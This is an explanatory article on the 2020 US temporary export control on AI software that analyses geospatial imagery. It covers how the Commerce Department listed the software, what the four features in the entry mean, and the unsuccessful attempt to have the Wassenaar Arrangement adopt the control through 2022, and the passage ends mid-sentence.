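# The 2020 US export control on AI software for analysing geospatial imagery, and the attempt to have the Wassenaar Arrangement adopt it

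## How the United States can control an item that is on no list

On 6 January 2020 the United States began to require a licence to export a narrow kind of artificial intelligence software, which trains a neural network to find objects such as vehicles and houses in geospatial imagery (for example, satellite photographs). The requirement covered every destination except Canada. No other country controlled the software at the time. The requirement came from a temporary rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), which took effect on the day it was published. The rule included a plan to propose the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keep common lists of arms and sensitive goods.

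### The US list and the Wassenaar lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The core of the regulations is the Commerce Control List, which had about 500 entries in 2012. Each entry describes a type of item and has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An exporter compares a product with these descriptions. If one fits, the entry gives the reasons for control, and a country chart shows which destinations require a licence for those reasons. Weapons mostly fall under a separate list, the US Munitions List, which the State Department runs.

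The Commerce list identifies products by description, so a product that matches no entry is not on the list, however useful it might be to an army. Such a product is called EAR99 and is still subject to the EAR, but most EAR99 exports need no licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), the exceptions are exports to embargoed countries, to countries that the United States designates as supporters of terrorism, and to certain restricted users or for restricted uses.

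Many descriptions on the US list match ones the United States has agreed with other governments. For conventional arms and dual-use items, governments agree these descriptions through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996. Its predecessor was COCOM, a Cold War committee of 17 states that restricted exports to communist countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes it as a voluntary association that is not based on a treaty and has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance.

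The Arrangement makes decisions at its Plenary, a meeting of all members normally held once a year, in December. An Experts Group works on the lists beforehand. Every decision requires consensus, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, so any of the 42 members can block an addition. The deliberations are confidential. Russia, Ukraine, India and the United States are members, but China is not. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, a law firm's briefing, reports that Russia has blocked updates since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Some changes have still passed, as NTI records list changes in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

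Agreement at the Plenary does not by itself bind exporters. Each member applies the lists through its own law and makes its own decision on each licence. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that in some countries an addition has no force until the government amends a schedule to its export law. In other countries, the law refers to the latest version of the Wassenaar list, so an addition takes effect at once. The European Union has to update its own list, which takes time. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September that the European Commission had just brought in decisions from 2025. In the United States, BIS publishes a rule that amends the Commerce Control List.

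So a long time can pass between when government officials first worry about an item and when a licence officer can stop its export. If the United States imposes a unilateral control in the meantime, meaning that it acts alone, foreign suppliers can still sell the same thing.

### The 0Y521 series

In April 2012, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a way to act during that wait. Its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) established the 0Y521 series, a group of temporary ECCNs for items that no other entry describes. BIS said it was "essentially inserting an empty box", which it would fill as it identified items to control.

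Officials usually find candidates for the 0Y521 series through requests from companies. A company unsure about its product can ask the State Department whether it is a munition, or ask BIS which ECCN it falls under, and several agencies then review the request. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), a client note by the lawyer Kevin Wolf and colleagues, explains that when the product is new, the officials may conclude that it is legally not a munition but that the Commerce list does not control it tightly enough for its sensitivity. They can then put it in the 0Y521 series as a placeholder. Officials may also find items in any other way.

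The Commerce Department must then formally find, with the concurrence of the Departments of Defense and State, that the item gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy reasons justify the control. During the 2011 consultation on the series, a commenter asked BIS to drop the foreign policy ground. BIS refused because it wanted to be able to act alone and quickly, before other governments had agreed to anything. It did promise a "fairly high threshold" for the military ground. Its January 2020 wording was looser than that promise, saying that items in the series "may provide" a significant advantage, where the regulation has "provide at least". BIS did not disclose which ground applied to the imagery software or what danger it had in mind.

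Once the three departments agree, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a description of the item in a table at the back of the EAR, and the licence requirement can begin that day. BIS does not publish a draft first. It said in 2012 that warning exporters of a coming control on an emerging technology would probably harm national security. Presumably it feared that they would rush to ship before the control began. BIS also declined to consult selected companies because it considered this unfair to the others, though it said that its standing industry advisory committees would review drafts. Companies cannot appeal against the classification, because it rests on a judgement about advantage or foreign policy and not on a technical reading of the product. BIS did invite public comments on the control of the imagery software, until 6 March 2020, but the control was already in force.

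In 2020 the licence requirement applied to exports to every country but Canada, and the only exception covered exports for official use by US government agencies and personnel. Officials review each application separately and consider whether the export could add to a country's military capabilities in a way that would upset a region's military balance. They can approve any number of applications, so the requirement is not a ban.

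A 0Y521 entry is temporary and lasts one year from the date of listing. The item then drops to EAR99, unless BIS has moved it to another ECCN or extended the temporary one. BIS may extend the entry twice, for a year each time, if the US government has submitted a proposal for multilateral control to the relevant regime. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) restated this condition when it first extended the control on imagery software. To extend an entry beyond three years, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, must determine that doing so is in the national security or foreign policy interest of the United States. BIS must publish that determination in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The eCFR's *Regional stability* still contained these limits in June 2026. The imagery software was listed on 6 January 2020, so its control would expire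 on 6 January 2021, or on the same date in 2022 or 2023 if BIS extended it once or twice.

Wolf and colleagues at Akin Gump explain the proposal requirement as a guard against unilateral controls that last for years. It is a modest guard, because the government only has to submit a proposal, and the other members need not have accepted or even discussed it. BIS also loosened the time limit before the series existed. Its July 2011 draft set an absolute maximum of three years, which some commenters complained was already too long. BIS replied that negotiations might, in rare cases, need more time, and it added a power for the Under Secretary to continue the control beyond three years.

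The grounds for a listing do not include urgency, though commentators have called this an emergency procedure. In the January 2020 rule, the word "emergency" appears only in the name of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

According to the key published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the 0 in 0D521 is the category for nuclear and miscellaneous items, and the D is the group for software. The other groups are A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials and E for technology, and the Y in "0Y521" stands for whichever letter applies. The 5 marks a control that rests on the Commerce Department's own determination, which in practice means a unilateral one. The last two digits, 21, copy Category XXI of the US Munitions List, "Miscellaneous Articles", under which the State Department has a similar power over military items. "No. 1" is the software's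 place in the table under that code. BIS put the whole series in category 0 because five codes in each of the ten categories would have added fifty entries to a list of about 500.

### Section 1758

By 2020 BIS could also have used Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in August 2018. It requires the government to run a continuing interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far foreign countries have developed a technology, how a control might affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would do much to stop its spread. The process must include a period of public notice and comment. Commerce must then establish "appropriate controls" on each technology identified, and must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo.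 The Secretary of State must propose that the relevant multilateral regime control it too.

BIS began the public part of this work on 19 November 2018 with its notice on emerging technologies. It listed 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonics, and asked for comments within a month on how to identify the specific technologies within them that deserved control. The second category, artificial intelligence and machine learning, had eleven examples. One was computer vision, which BIS described as object recognition and image understanding, a phrase that also fairly describes what the imagery software does. The notice itself imposed no controls, but BIS expected it to lead to proposed rules for new ECCNs. Many in industry expected something worse, and Wolf and colleagues recall nearly three years of speculation about whether the Trump administration would impose unilateral controls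 on whole categories of technology.

Section 1758 also has a three-year rule, which Wolf and colleagues treat as the same as the 0Y521 rule, but the two differ in when the period starts and what happens when it ends. The Section 1758 period starts on the date of the proposal to the regime, whereas the 0Y521 period starts when BIS lists the item. If the regime has not adopted the technology after three years, Section 1758 says the head of the responsible agency "may determine" whether national security concerns warrant keeping the unilateral control. The section contains no automatic lapse, so the control would apparently remain in force if the official did nothing, whereas a 0Y521 control would expire.

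An agency that wanted a lasting control therefore had good reason to prefer Section 1758. Section 1758 would also have required it to hear from industry before deciding, and industry often knows more than the government about matters such as whether comparable software is already on sale abroad. The advantage of 0Y521 was that BIS could impose a near-worldwide requirement at once and without warning.

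Wolf and colleagues asked why BIS chose the older 0Y521 procedure and answered, "We do not know." They guessed that the agencies wanted an immediate control and read the notice-and-comment requirement in Section 1758 as an obligation to publish a proposed rule first. The statute gives this guess some support but does not settle the matter. Section 1758 allows interim controls, and Commerce can impose one by informing a person that a license is required. But that power extends only to technology that the interagency process has already identified, and the process has to include a comment period. BIS might have argued that the 2018 notice had supplied one, but that would have been a stretch for a product that the notice described in no more detail than "computer vision", and using 0Y521 meant that BIS did not have to make the argument.

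### Whether this was an "emerging technology" control

Lawyers disagreed about whether the rule was an "emerging technology" control. The Akin Gump note, published the same day as the rule, included the heading "This is Not an 'Emerging Technology' Control, As Such". A month later, a White & Case client alert, *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues First "Emerging Technology" Control* (Burke, Jalinous and colleagues, 2020), presented the rule as the first product of the 2018 notice.

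Akin Gump had the stronger case on procedure. The January 2020 rule cites the Export Control Reform Act as BIS's general authority, but it does not mention Section 1758 or use the phrase "emerging technology". The two firms were closer on the subject matter than their headings suggest. The 0Y521 regulation describes the items in the series as "typically emerging technologies", and Akin Gump had written in an earlier note, *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, that Section 1758 "essentially codifies" the 2012 process. BIS later used the term in its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which extended the control for the second time. The full title includes "an Emerging Technology", and the document describes the control as "consistent with Section 1758", which is a weaker statement than saying that BIS had acted under that section.

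The label matters to companies because it can affect foreign investment in them. Technologies that BIS controls as emerging or foundational count as "critical technologies" in the law on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government body that reviews foreign stakes in American businesses for security risks. Burke and colleagues concluded that CFIUS could now review certain investments in a company that developed the imagery software, including some that gave the investor no control, and that the parties might have to notify CFIUS in advance. This would apply even if the company never exported anything. But the label may have mattered less than their alert implies, because the law separately counts as critical technologies any items on the Commerce Control List that BIS controls for reasons of regional stability, which is the stated reason for every 0Y521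 entry. The software would then have been a critical technology whichever firm had the label right.

The label also affects how long the control could last without agreement at Wassenaar. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had treated it as a Section 1758 control, the three years would have run from the proposal, with no fixed end. In the 2022 extension, BIS called the software an emerging technology but still said it would become EAR99 on 6 January 2023, exactly three years after the first listing, unless BIS acted again.

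## What the rule covered and how an exporter had to judge a product

The entry for 0D521 No. 1 began with a general description: geospatial imagery software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, which is a layered image-recognition model that learns visual patterns from labelled examples. The training had to serve the automated analysis of geospatial imagery and point clouds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then listed four features, and the entry covered only software that had all of them:

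1. It has a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to make positive and negative samples.
2. It makes the positive samples more alike by normalising their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains a deep convolutional neural network on the samples to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in geospatial imagery, by "matching the rotational pattern" of the positive samples with that of objects in the imagery.

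The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept this wording in both extensions of the rule. Its *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) replaced only the expiry date, and in 2022 BIS reprinted the whole entry with a new expiry date.

### How the four features build a detector

Suppose an analyst wants to find one model of pickup truck in satellite photographs. In the interface, the analyst draws boxes around 360 of these trucks as positive samples and around other things, such as vans and shipping containers, as negative samples.

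The trucks still look different from one sample to the next. A six-metre truck is 20 pixels long in a photograph where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, but only 12 pixels long where each covers 50 centimetres, so the software resizes the samples to a common scale. It also evens out the colours, because one photograph may come from a bright noon and another from a hazy morning. Rotation is a bigger problem in satellite photographs than in street-level ones, where a truck nearly always appears with its wheels at the bottom. Seen from above, a truck may point in any direction. If the trucks point in 36 directions, ten degrees apart, the 360 samples contain only about ten examples of each direction. The software turns every sample so that the truck points to the top of the picture, which gives 360 examples of a single direction.

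During training, the network then scores each sample as truck or not truck, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the errors. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, and each filter gives a high score where it meets a certain pattern, such as an edge at a particular slant. The same filters pass over the whole picture, so the truck's position makes little difference, but its orientation matters because a filter for vertical edges scores low on horizontal ones.

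A network trained only on trucks pointing to the top of the image would therefore miss most of the trucks in a new photograph. The fourth feature apparently addresses this. On one reading, the software turns each patch of the photograph through 36 positions, ten degrees apart, and runs the detector at each one. A truck at 140 degrees matches when the software turns the patch back by 140 degrees, and every truck is within five degrees of one of the positions. This requires 36 checks for each patch instead of one.

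BIS did not explain what it meant by a "rotational pattern", though. Akin Gump wondered whether the phrase just meant that the software can compare images of the same object from different angles. The firm suggested that this ability might be common among image-recognition programs. If so, the fourth feature hardly narrows the entry.

SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics, submitted a comment to BIS with a related worry. SPIE's *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* explains that the terms "rotational normalization" and "rotational pattern" might catch particular network designs, such as harmonic networks, whose filters are built to handle rotation. The risk looks small for the designs themselves, because a network design has no graphical interface and a network that handles rotation has little need of samples that the software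 has already rotated. But a finished product that used such a network and normalised its samples anyway could meet the description.

Many developers instead handle rotation by copying each sample at all 36 angles and training the network on the resulting 12,960 pictures. This increases the variation among the samples, whereas the entry describes software that reduces it, so the control arguably would not cover a tool built this way. Of two products with the same customers and much the same results, one could be controlled and the other not because of a preparatory step that the customers never see.

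The phrase "geospatial imagery and point clouds" is also awkward. A point cloud is a set of points with coordinates, which a laser scanner on an aircraft or a car can produce. BIS added a note that a point cloud is "also known as a digital surface model", although surveyors normally use that term for a grid of heights calculated from a point cloud. It is unclear whether software had to handle both kinds of data to be covered. Read literally, the "and" excludes a tool that works only with photographs, which BIS can hardly have intended. Akin Gump's note uses "and" in some places and "or" in another.

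### The meaning of "specially designed"

The EAR defines "specially designed" at length. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the functions described in the entry. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, considered under another entry that controls equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. The opener can also send a triggering signal, but it has a short range and simple coding, so it is not specially designed for explosives. By the same logic, a general program for training neural networks can learn from satellite photographs without being specially designed for them.

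Lawyers disagreed about how much these words narrowed the control. Flicker, Dayanim and Hutchison (2020), in *New Export Regulations on AI Software Could Signal Narrow Approach*, a client alert from the law firm Paul Hastings, noted that the software had to perform all four functions, but singled out the phrase "specially designed" as "a narrowing factor". They thought it could exclude software that could do the job but had been developed for something else. *Commerce Zooms in on AI Software for Geospatial Imagery Analysis*, from the law firm Cooley, warned that the definition is broad and can sometimes capture software that is merely capable of use with such networks.

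Cooley was probably thinking of a second part of the definition, which covers software "for use in or with" a listed commodity. That part matters little here, because the EAR distinguish commodities from software, and a neural network is software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) also direct exporters to the "peculiarly responsible" test when an entry controls software specially designed for a particular function. Flicker and colleagues' reading is therefore better, though Cooley was right that the answer depends on the facts of each product.

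Software that meets the test may still be exempt under one of several exclusions. One covers software developed for general purposes, with no particular commodity or type of commodity in mind. A company can use this exclusion only if it can prove that purpose with documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts. It can also ask BIS to rule that the label does not apply to its software, but the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State must all agree.

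### Four invented products

The products below are illustrations, not real cases.

Suppose a company sells mapping agencies a desktop program in which users mark vehicles in satellite photographs and aerial laser scans. The program adjusts these samples to the same size, colour balance and direction, trains a deep convolutional network, and then searches new photographs at 36 angles. It is 0D521 software because it has all four features and the company developed it specifically for this work. If the company replaced the graphical interface with a command line that read the samples from a file, the program would lack the first feature and the entry would no longer cover it, although it would be just as useful to an army.

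An exporter does not need to check a general-purpose machine-learning library for the four features if a research group has posted it on a public website where anyone can download it and pass it on. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software that its owner has made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination is not subject to the EAR, with exceptions for some encryption software and for files used to make firearms. This exclusion would not cover a private product that a company built on top of the library, because the company has not published its own code.

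The hardest case is a tool that makes road maps from lidar, the laser scanners that some cars carry to measure distances. Staff mark parked cars and traffic signs in the point clouds, and a convolutional network learns to find them. Traffic signs are nearly always upright, so many such tools do not normalise rotation and would fall outside the rule. But if a tool converts the scans into a view from above and turns every parked car to face the same way, whether the rule covers it depends on the word "geospatial", which the EAR do not define. Akin Gump pointed out that some readers might apply the word to any data associated with a location, even a panoramic phone video with GPS data, and others only to data from satellites and surveillance aircraft. SPIE thought BIS probably meant aerial imagery but wanted BIS to write that into the rule, in case officials later reinterpreted it.

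Law firms told their clients different things on this point. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) called the scope "highly circumscribed" and related it to satellite and other aerial imagery. The title of Braverman and Wong (2020), *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology*, went on to say that the control included some software used for autonomous vehicles. Procopio's headline, *U.S. Commerce Department Bans Export of Certain Self-Driving Vehicle Software*, went furthest. It was wrong to call the control a ban, since BIS could grant licences, and the entry mentions vehicles only as objects that a user might look for. A careful maker of the road-mapping tool would still have asked BIS for a ruling. It might also have argued that a tool which reads only laser scans lacks the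 fourth feature, because it does not find objects in "imagery".

The desktop program would fall outside the entry if it were built on a transformer, because that type of network is not "convolutional". A transformer compares patches of a picture with one another instead of sliding filters across it. The answer is less clear for the many networks that mix the two designs. The word "deep" had no official meaning either, and ArentFox Schiff's *US Issues First Unilateral Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software* expected engineers to ask how many layers a network needs before it counts as deep.

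### What a positive answer meant

A company whose product fitted the entry needed a licence to export it to any country except Canada, and the only licence exception was for US government use. The requirement also applied when a foreign customer sent the software to another country or passed it to someone else in the same country.

Companies that had exported the software before 6 January 2020 had not broken the rule, but ArentFox Schiff warned that updates would quite likely need a licence because the usual exception for software updates was not available. A foreign customer who had bought the program in 2019 could keep using it but might have to wait for a bug fix. The firm advised companies to classify their own products first and record their reasons. If unsure, they could request an official classification, though the firm expected BIS to be slow while it reviewed the public comments.

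The Bureau of Industry and Security also counts the release of source code, the program as its developers write it, to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. Releasing object code, the version that a computer runs, does not count. A foreign employee in an American office could therefore use the finished program without a licence, but generally needed one to read its source code. Akin Gump noted that the source code restriction applied even to a foreign person on a work visa who had created the software. Canadians, permanent residents and some people with asylum were exempt. Braverman and Wong told companies to keep other foreign nationals from accessing the "technology" in general, which was more cautious than the rule required.

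The rule did not cover technology, which in export control means the know-how to develop, produce or use an item. Squire Patton Boggs (2020), a law firm, concluded that a company could still share the know-how to develop 0D521 software. An engineer could explain to a colleague abroad how to write the program but could not send the code. The rule also did not cover hardware that ran the software, or services, so a company could analyse photographs in the United States and sell the results to a foreign client. The wording also seems to exclude a finished detector sold without the tool that trained it, because the detector itself would not select samples or train anything.

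Universities and laboratories had a separate exclusion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2021) leaves such software outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. The exclusion does not cover controlled software that a laboratory obtains to do the research. In a notice titled *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence*, Berkeley Lab asked any staff who knew of software with the four features to contact the export compliance office.

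The classification also exposed a company to CFIUS review of foreign investment. Flicker and colleagues wrote that this review was mandatory whenever a foreign investor sought control of such a business, a stronger claim than Burke and colleagues made.

### Complaints about breadth and consultation

The public comment period ended in March 2020. The Internet Association, a trade group, told BIS that the rule covered "a range of widely available machine learning applications" that had nothing to do with national security. In April, Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce's Export Control on AI Software Causing Confusion, Industry Says* reported similar complaints from interviews. Sanjay Kumar, who headed the World Geospatial Industry Council, said its member companies did not know whether the control applied to them. He compared selling geospatial software without AI to supplying a human body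 without blood. Ken Montgomery of the Computing Technology Industry Association expected a "significant compliance burden" and objected that such software was already available worldwide.

Some of this was exaggerated. No company had to remove AI from its products, and the requirement that a product have all four features excluded most machine-learning software, which has no interface for picking objects out of satellite photographs. The requirement was less reassuring for companies that sold such tools, because almost any program that lets an analyst train a detector on satellite photographs has an interface for choosing samples and a training function. Whether such a program was controlled therefore depended on the other two features, the normalisation step and the rotational matching, and the rule described these in terms that SPIE found undefined. The control was narrow if BIS read these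 terms strictly, but an exporter could not know that it would.

Several people told Export Compliance Daily that BIS should have asked industry before the rule took effect. A trade expert in the car industry said that BIS officials openly admit they are not technologists, and often do not understand exactly what a draft covers until companies explain it. BIS's concern about giving exporters advance warning may justify imposing the control immediately, but it does not explain why BIS left the terms undefined for the next three years, when secrecy no longer mattered.

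BIS could still get technical advice in private from its standing advisory committees. Jennifer O'Bryan, SPIE's director of government affairs, chaired the one on sensors and instrumentation. She told Export Compliance Daily that some of the terms "desperately need some sort of definition", so if her committee saw a draft, its advice had not resolved the lack of definitions. O'Bryan believed that BIS meant the control to be narrow and hoped the comments would lead it to issue guidance. BIS had promised to address comments in a later rule "if appropriate", but it did not respond to them or define any of the terms in either extension.

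### Which product prompted the rule

The entry is so detailed that it reads like a description of one product. Barbara Ryan, a policy adviser to the World Geospatial Industry Council, told Export Compliance Daily that the wording made her wonder, "Who do they want to target?" She thought BIS could have dealt directly with whichever company or country it had in mind. BIS declined to comment.

Squire Patton Boggs wrote in January 2020 that the software "appears" to have been EAR99, and that officials decided to control it after a company asked the government to classify a product. This is a reasonable inference. Akin Gump described such requests as the usual source of 0Y521 listings, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already used the same table, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, to list a single product. That 2015 entry covers the XBS Epoxy system, a material that hides critical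 components from X-ray imaging. BIS also allows entries to identify an item by its model number.

Squire Patton Boggs also thought that the classification request explained why BIS did not have to publish a proposed rule first. This is less convincing, because the 0Y521 procedure does not require a proposed rule, regardless of how officials learn of an item. Officials could equally have based the description on research papers or intelligence reports, and BIS did not name a product or company in the original rule or in either extension.

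## Taking the proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, 2020 to 2022

The control could not apply to foreign suppliers unless other countries adopted it, and BIS could not extend it without a proposal to a multilateral regime. Wassenaar members would normally have held three Plenaries in the three years from January 2020, but they cancelled two.

### How a proposal becomes a control

A member government submits a written proposal, normally at the start of the year. According to *Updating the control lists*, a training script from the French public agency Expertise France, the proposal sets out the current text, the proposed change, the background, how easily states could control the item, and any link with other regimes. The Arrangement has drafting guidelines on definitions, units of measure and references to technical standards. Members submit about 100 proposals a year, from new entries to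 editorial corrections.

Government specialists discuss the proposals in the Experts Group, which meets in April, June and September. They exchange written questions and answers, and the sponsor can revise or withdraw its proposal at any time. The binding vote comes in September. The results then go to the General Working Group, which handles policy, and to the Plenary in December.

Many proposals fail to reach consensus. Members considered 102 proposals in 2019 and agreed on about 52 per cent, according to figures that Philip Griffiths, then head of the Arrangement's secretariat, presented at a seminar in Tokyo (Griffiths, 2020, *Wassenaar Arrangement Updates*). The United States has sometimes done better. According to a leaked US diplomatic cable from 2008, American negotiators had won agreement in the Experts Group on 15 of their 17 proposals, and Russia alone was blocking one of the other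 two.

National law can then take a long time to reflect these changes. Expertise France gives a French example in which a change to the list of military goods reaches the national decree more than a year after the Plenary adopts it.

### The proposal against the selection criteria

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Public Docs Vol III Comp. of Best Practice Documents* (2018) includes its criteria for choosing which dual-use items to control. An item should be a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Members should also consider whether the item is available outside the membership, whether they can control its export effectively and specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already controls it. The document does not say that an item must meet every criterion.

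The imagery software had a good claim to military importance. Armies look for vehicles in satellite photographs, and a tool that can train a detector for almost any object lets a few analysts search much more ground. US officials could justify the domestic listing by citing an advantage to the United States. But in Vienna, where the Arrangement meets, they had to persuade other governments to restrict their own companies for the sake of regional and international security. BIS did not publish the case it made to them.

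Industry pressed hardest on availability abroad but offered little evidence. SPIE wrote that there was evidence of progress in countries outside the Arrangement that "may already exceed the control parameters", but named no country, company or product. Ken Montgomery of the Computing Technology Industry Association objected similarly, arguing that industry, academia and governments worldwide "are capable of building" such software. That does not show that anyone was selling it, and Export Compliance Daily printed no examples from him.

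Their claim was still plausible. SPIE could name published network designs that handle rotation, general machine-learning libraries are free to download, and China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. But to make a convincing case, they would have needed to identify a foreign product with all four features in the US description, or at least one that did the same job equally well.

Montgomery's "worldwide" also includes Wassenaar members. If a company in Germany or Japan could make the software, that would weaken the case for a US-only control but would be a reason to seek a common one. The Internet Association (2020) feared that the US rule would help foreign innovators outpace American businesses. A Wassenaar control would have addressed part of this concern by bringing competitors in the other 41 member countries under similar rules, though it would not have covered Chinese companies.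 SPIE's broader argument that production in a non-member country makes a control ineffective is too strong as a general rule, because a control can still delay a buyer if the foreign product is worse or hard to obtain.

Like other software, the imagery program was hard to control effectively because a company can send it abroad without anything passing through customs. The US rule also left out the know-how for writing the program, and US law exempts code that its owner has published. Wassenaar members had listed other software despite these problems. *Wassenaar Nations Set New Export Controls* (Meyers, 2020) reported that in December 2019, at the last Plenary before the US proposal, members agreed to control cyberwarfare software, communications monitoring and digital investigative tools. A commercial imagery program with a graphical interface and paying customers would probably have been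 easier to control than much of the code used in cyber operations.

The proposal looked weakest on clear specification, because the US text contained no measurable threshold and left terms such as "rotational pattern" undefined. Members had recently been removing loose language from their lists. According to Expertise France, they reworded some entries for military goods between 2016 and 2019 because phrases such as "adapted for war use" seemed too subjective. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the proposal covered the software "as described in" the January 2020 rule, so American negotiators may have taken the undefined terms to Vienna, though they may have revised the wording after reading the public comments.

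Overlap with another regime was not a problem, because the three other main regimes deal with nuclear items, missiles and drones, and chemical and biological weapons. BIS had also found no existing entry that described the software.

### Two years without a Plenary

BIS reported on the proposal in two short notices. In the first, on 6 January 2021, it said that the United States had submitted the proposal to Wassenaar "in a timely manner", within the first year of the listing. The regime had not met because of the pandemic, so it had not considered the proposal. BIS extended the control for a year so that the government could keep pursuing the proposal in 2021.

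Independent evidence supports this account of 2020. *The multilateral export control regimes*, by Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that Wassenaar members held no meetings that year and did not carry out their usual technical review of the lists. None of the four main regimes held its annual plenary in 2020, and only the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, agreed to hold some official meetings online.

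It is unclear whether the United States submitted its proposal in time for the 2020 round. Members normally submit proposals at the start of the year, and BIS published its rule on 6 January. If the proposal was not ready until the summer, it might have had to wait for the 2021 round even without a pandemic. BIS's word "timely" suggests that the United States met the deadline, but BIS gave no date.

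In a second notice, on 6 January 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the pandemic had again restricted the Arrangement's work in 2021, leaving too little time to discuss the proposal properly. It extended the control for another year so that the United States could try again in 2022.

The pandemic is a weaker explanation for 2021, because members did change the lists that year. Brockmann reported in the next SIPRI yearbook that members cancelled the Plenary again but resumed some in-person meetings. They agreed to add a control on software for designing advanced chips and to extend one on substrates, the base materials on which manufacturers build electronic components. They also relaxed controls on high-performance computers, some lasers, and a type of radar now common in cars.

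BIS has described these changes as decisions of a December 2021 Plenary, for example in its press release *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls* (2022), but no such meeting seems to have taken place. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) describes the 2022 Plenary as the first since 2019. Members must have approved the 2021 changes in some other way, so the lack of a Plenary did not in itself prevent them from adopting a new control.

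It probably did make adoption harder. Brockmann had expected the proposals left over from 2020 to give the regimes a heavy workload in 2021, and Wassenaar members had fewer meetings than usual to deal with theirs. A proposal whose terms needed long discussion would have been affected more than an easy one. BIS may therefore be right that there was too little discussion, but this does not explain why members found time for the chip software and not for the imagery software. They may have run out of time, or started to discuss the imagery software and found that they disagreed.

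### The chip-design software that members accepted

The entry for chip-design software is a useful comparison because it also covers a specialised program with civilian and military users. BIS added it to the US list in August 2022, along with three other items from the 2021 decisions: the semiconductor materials gallium oxide and diamond, and a combustion technology for gas turbines. BIS classed all four as emerging or foundational technologies under Section 1758.

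The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) that the entry, 3D006, covers software specially designed for developing chips with "gate-all-around" transistors. A transistor's gate switches the current on and off, and in this type it completely encircles the channel that carries the current. BIS considered the design key to making chips at the 3-nanometre generation and below.

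The software must also be specially designed either to optimise the rules for a circuit's power or timing, or to turn a description of a circuit's signals and logic into GDSII or an equivalent standard. GDSII is a standard file format for the physical layout that goes to the factory. A technical note defines the main terms.

This specification is clearer than the one for the imagery software. An engineer can tell whether a transistor's gate surrounds its channel and whether a program produces a GDSII file. There is no comparable standard for a "rotational pattern", so two competent engineers could disagree about whether a program matches such patterns.

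The scope of the chip entry was also unclear. BIS acknowledged that chip-design programs are not distinguished by the type of circuit they produce, and that the "specially designed" test could be difficult to apply to particular programs because the answer might depend on proprietary information. It asked companies which features were particularly suited to gate-all-around circuits, and said that the replies might inform future Wassenaar proposals to revise the text. Members had therefore accepted an entry before its sponsors and regulators had worked out where it applied. Vague wording may have hurt the imagery proposal, but it cannot fully explain why the proposal failed.

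BIS also gave chip-software companies more warning than it had given makers of imagery software. On the recommendation of its technical advisory committees, it allowed 30 days for comments and delayed the entry's start by 60 days, to 14 October 2022. The licence requirement covered fewer countries than the one for imagery software, and exporters could use some licence exceptions. American makers of imagery software would presumably have gained similar relief if Wassenaar had adopted the imagery control and BIS had moved it to an ordinary entry.

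### The 2022 Plenary

By late 2022 the pandemic no longer prevented a normal meeting, and the Plenary took place in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December. Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February had created a new difficulty, because both countries had a say in every decision.

Work on the lists continued during the war. Members submitted 105 proposals for the 2022 review, according to Brockmann's account of that year in the yearbook. They adopted controls on supersonic flight technology and certain electric motors for submarines, and updated others on computers, lasers and equipment for jamming satellite navigation. Russia must have accepted these changes, or at least not opposed them. A general Russian refusal to cooperate therefore does not explain why the imagery proposal failed, although Russia could have objected to it in particular.

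Members also removed the "validity notes" from three earlier entries, which covered sub-orbital craft, lawful interception technology and digital investigation tools. The chair's statement describes the removal as confirming that the controls remained valid, so the notes had apparently made them provisional. Members could have adopted the imagery software control provisionally too if their only worry was that the technology would change quickly.

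Neither the chair's statement nor Brockmann's account mentions a control on geospatial imagery software. BIS's later rules point the same way:

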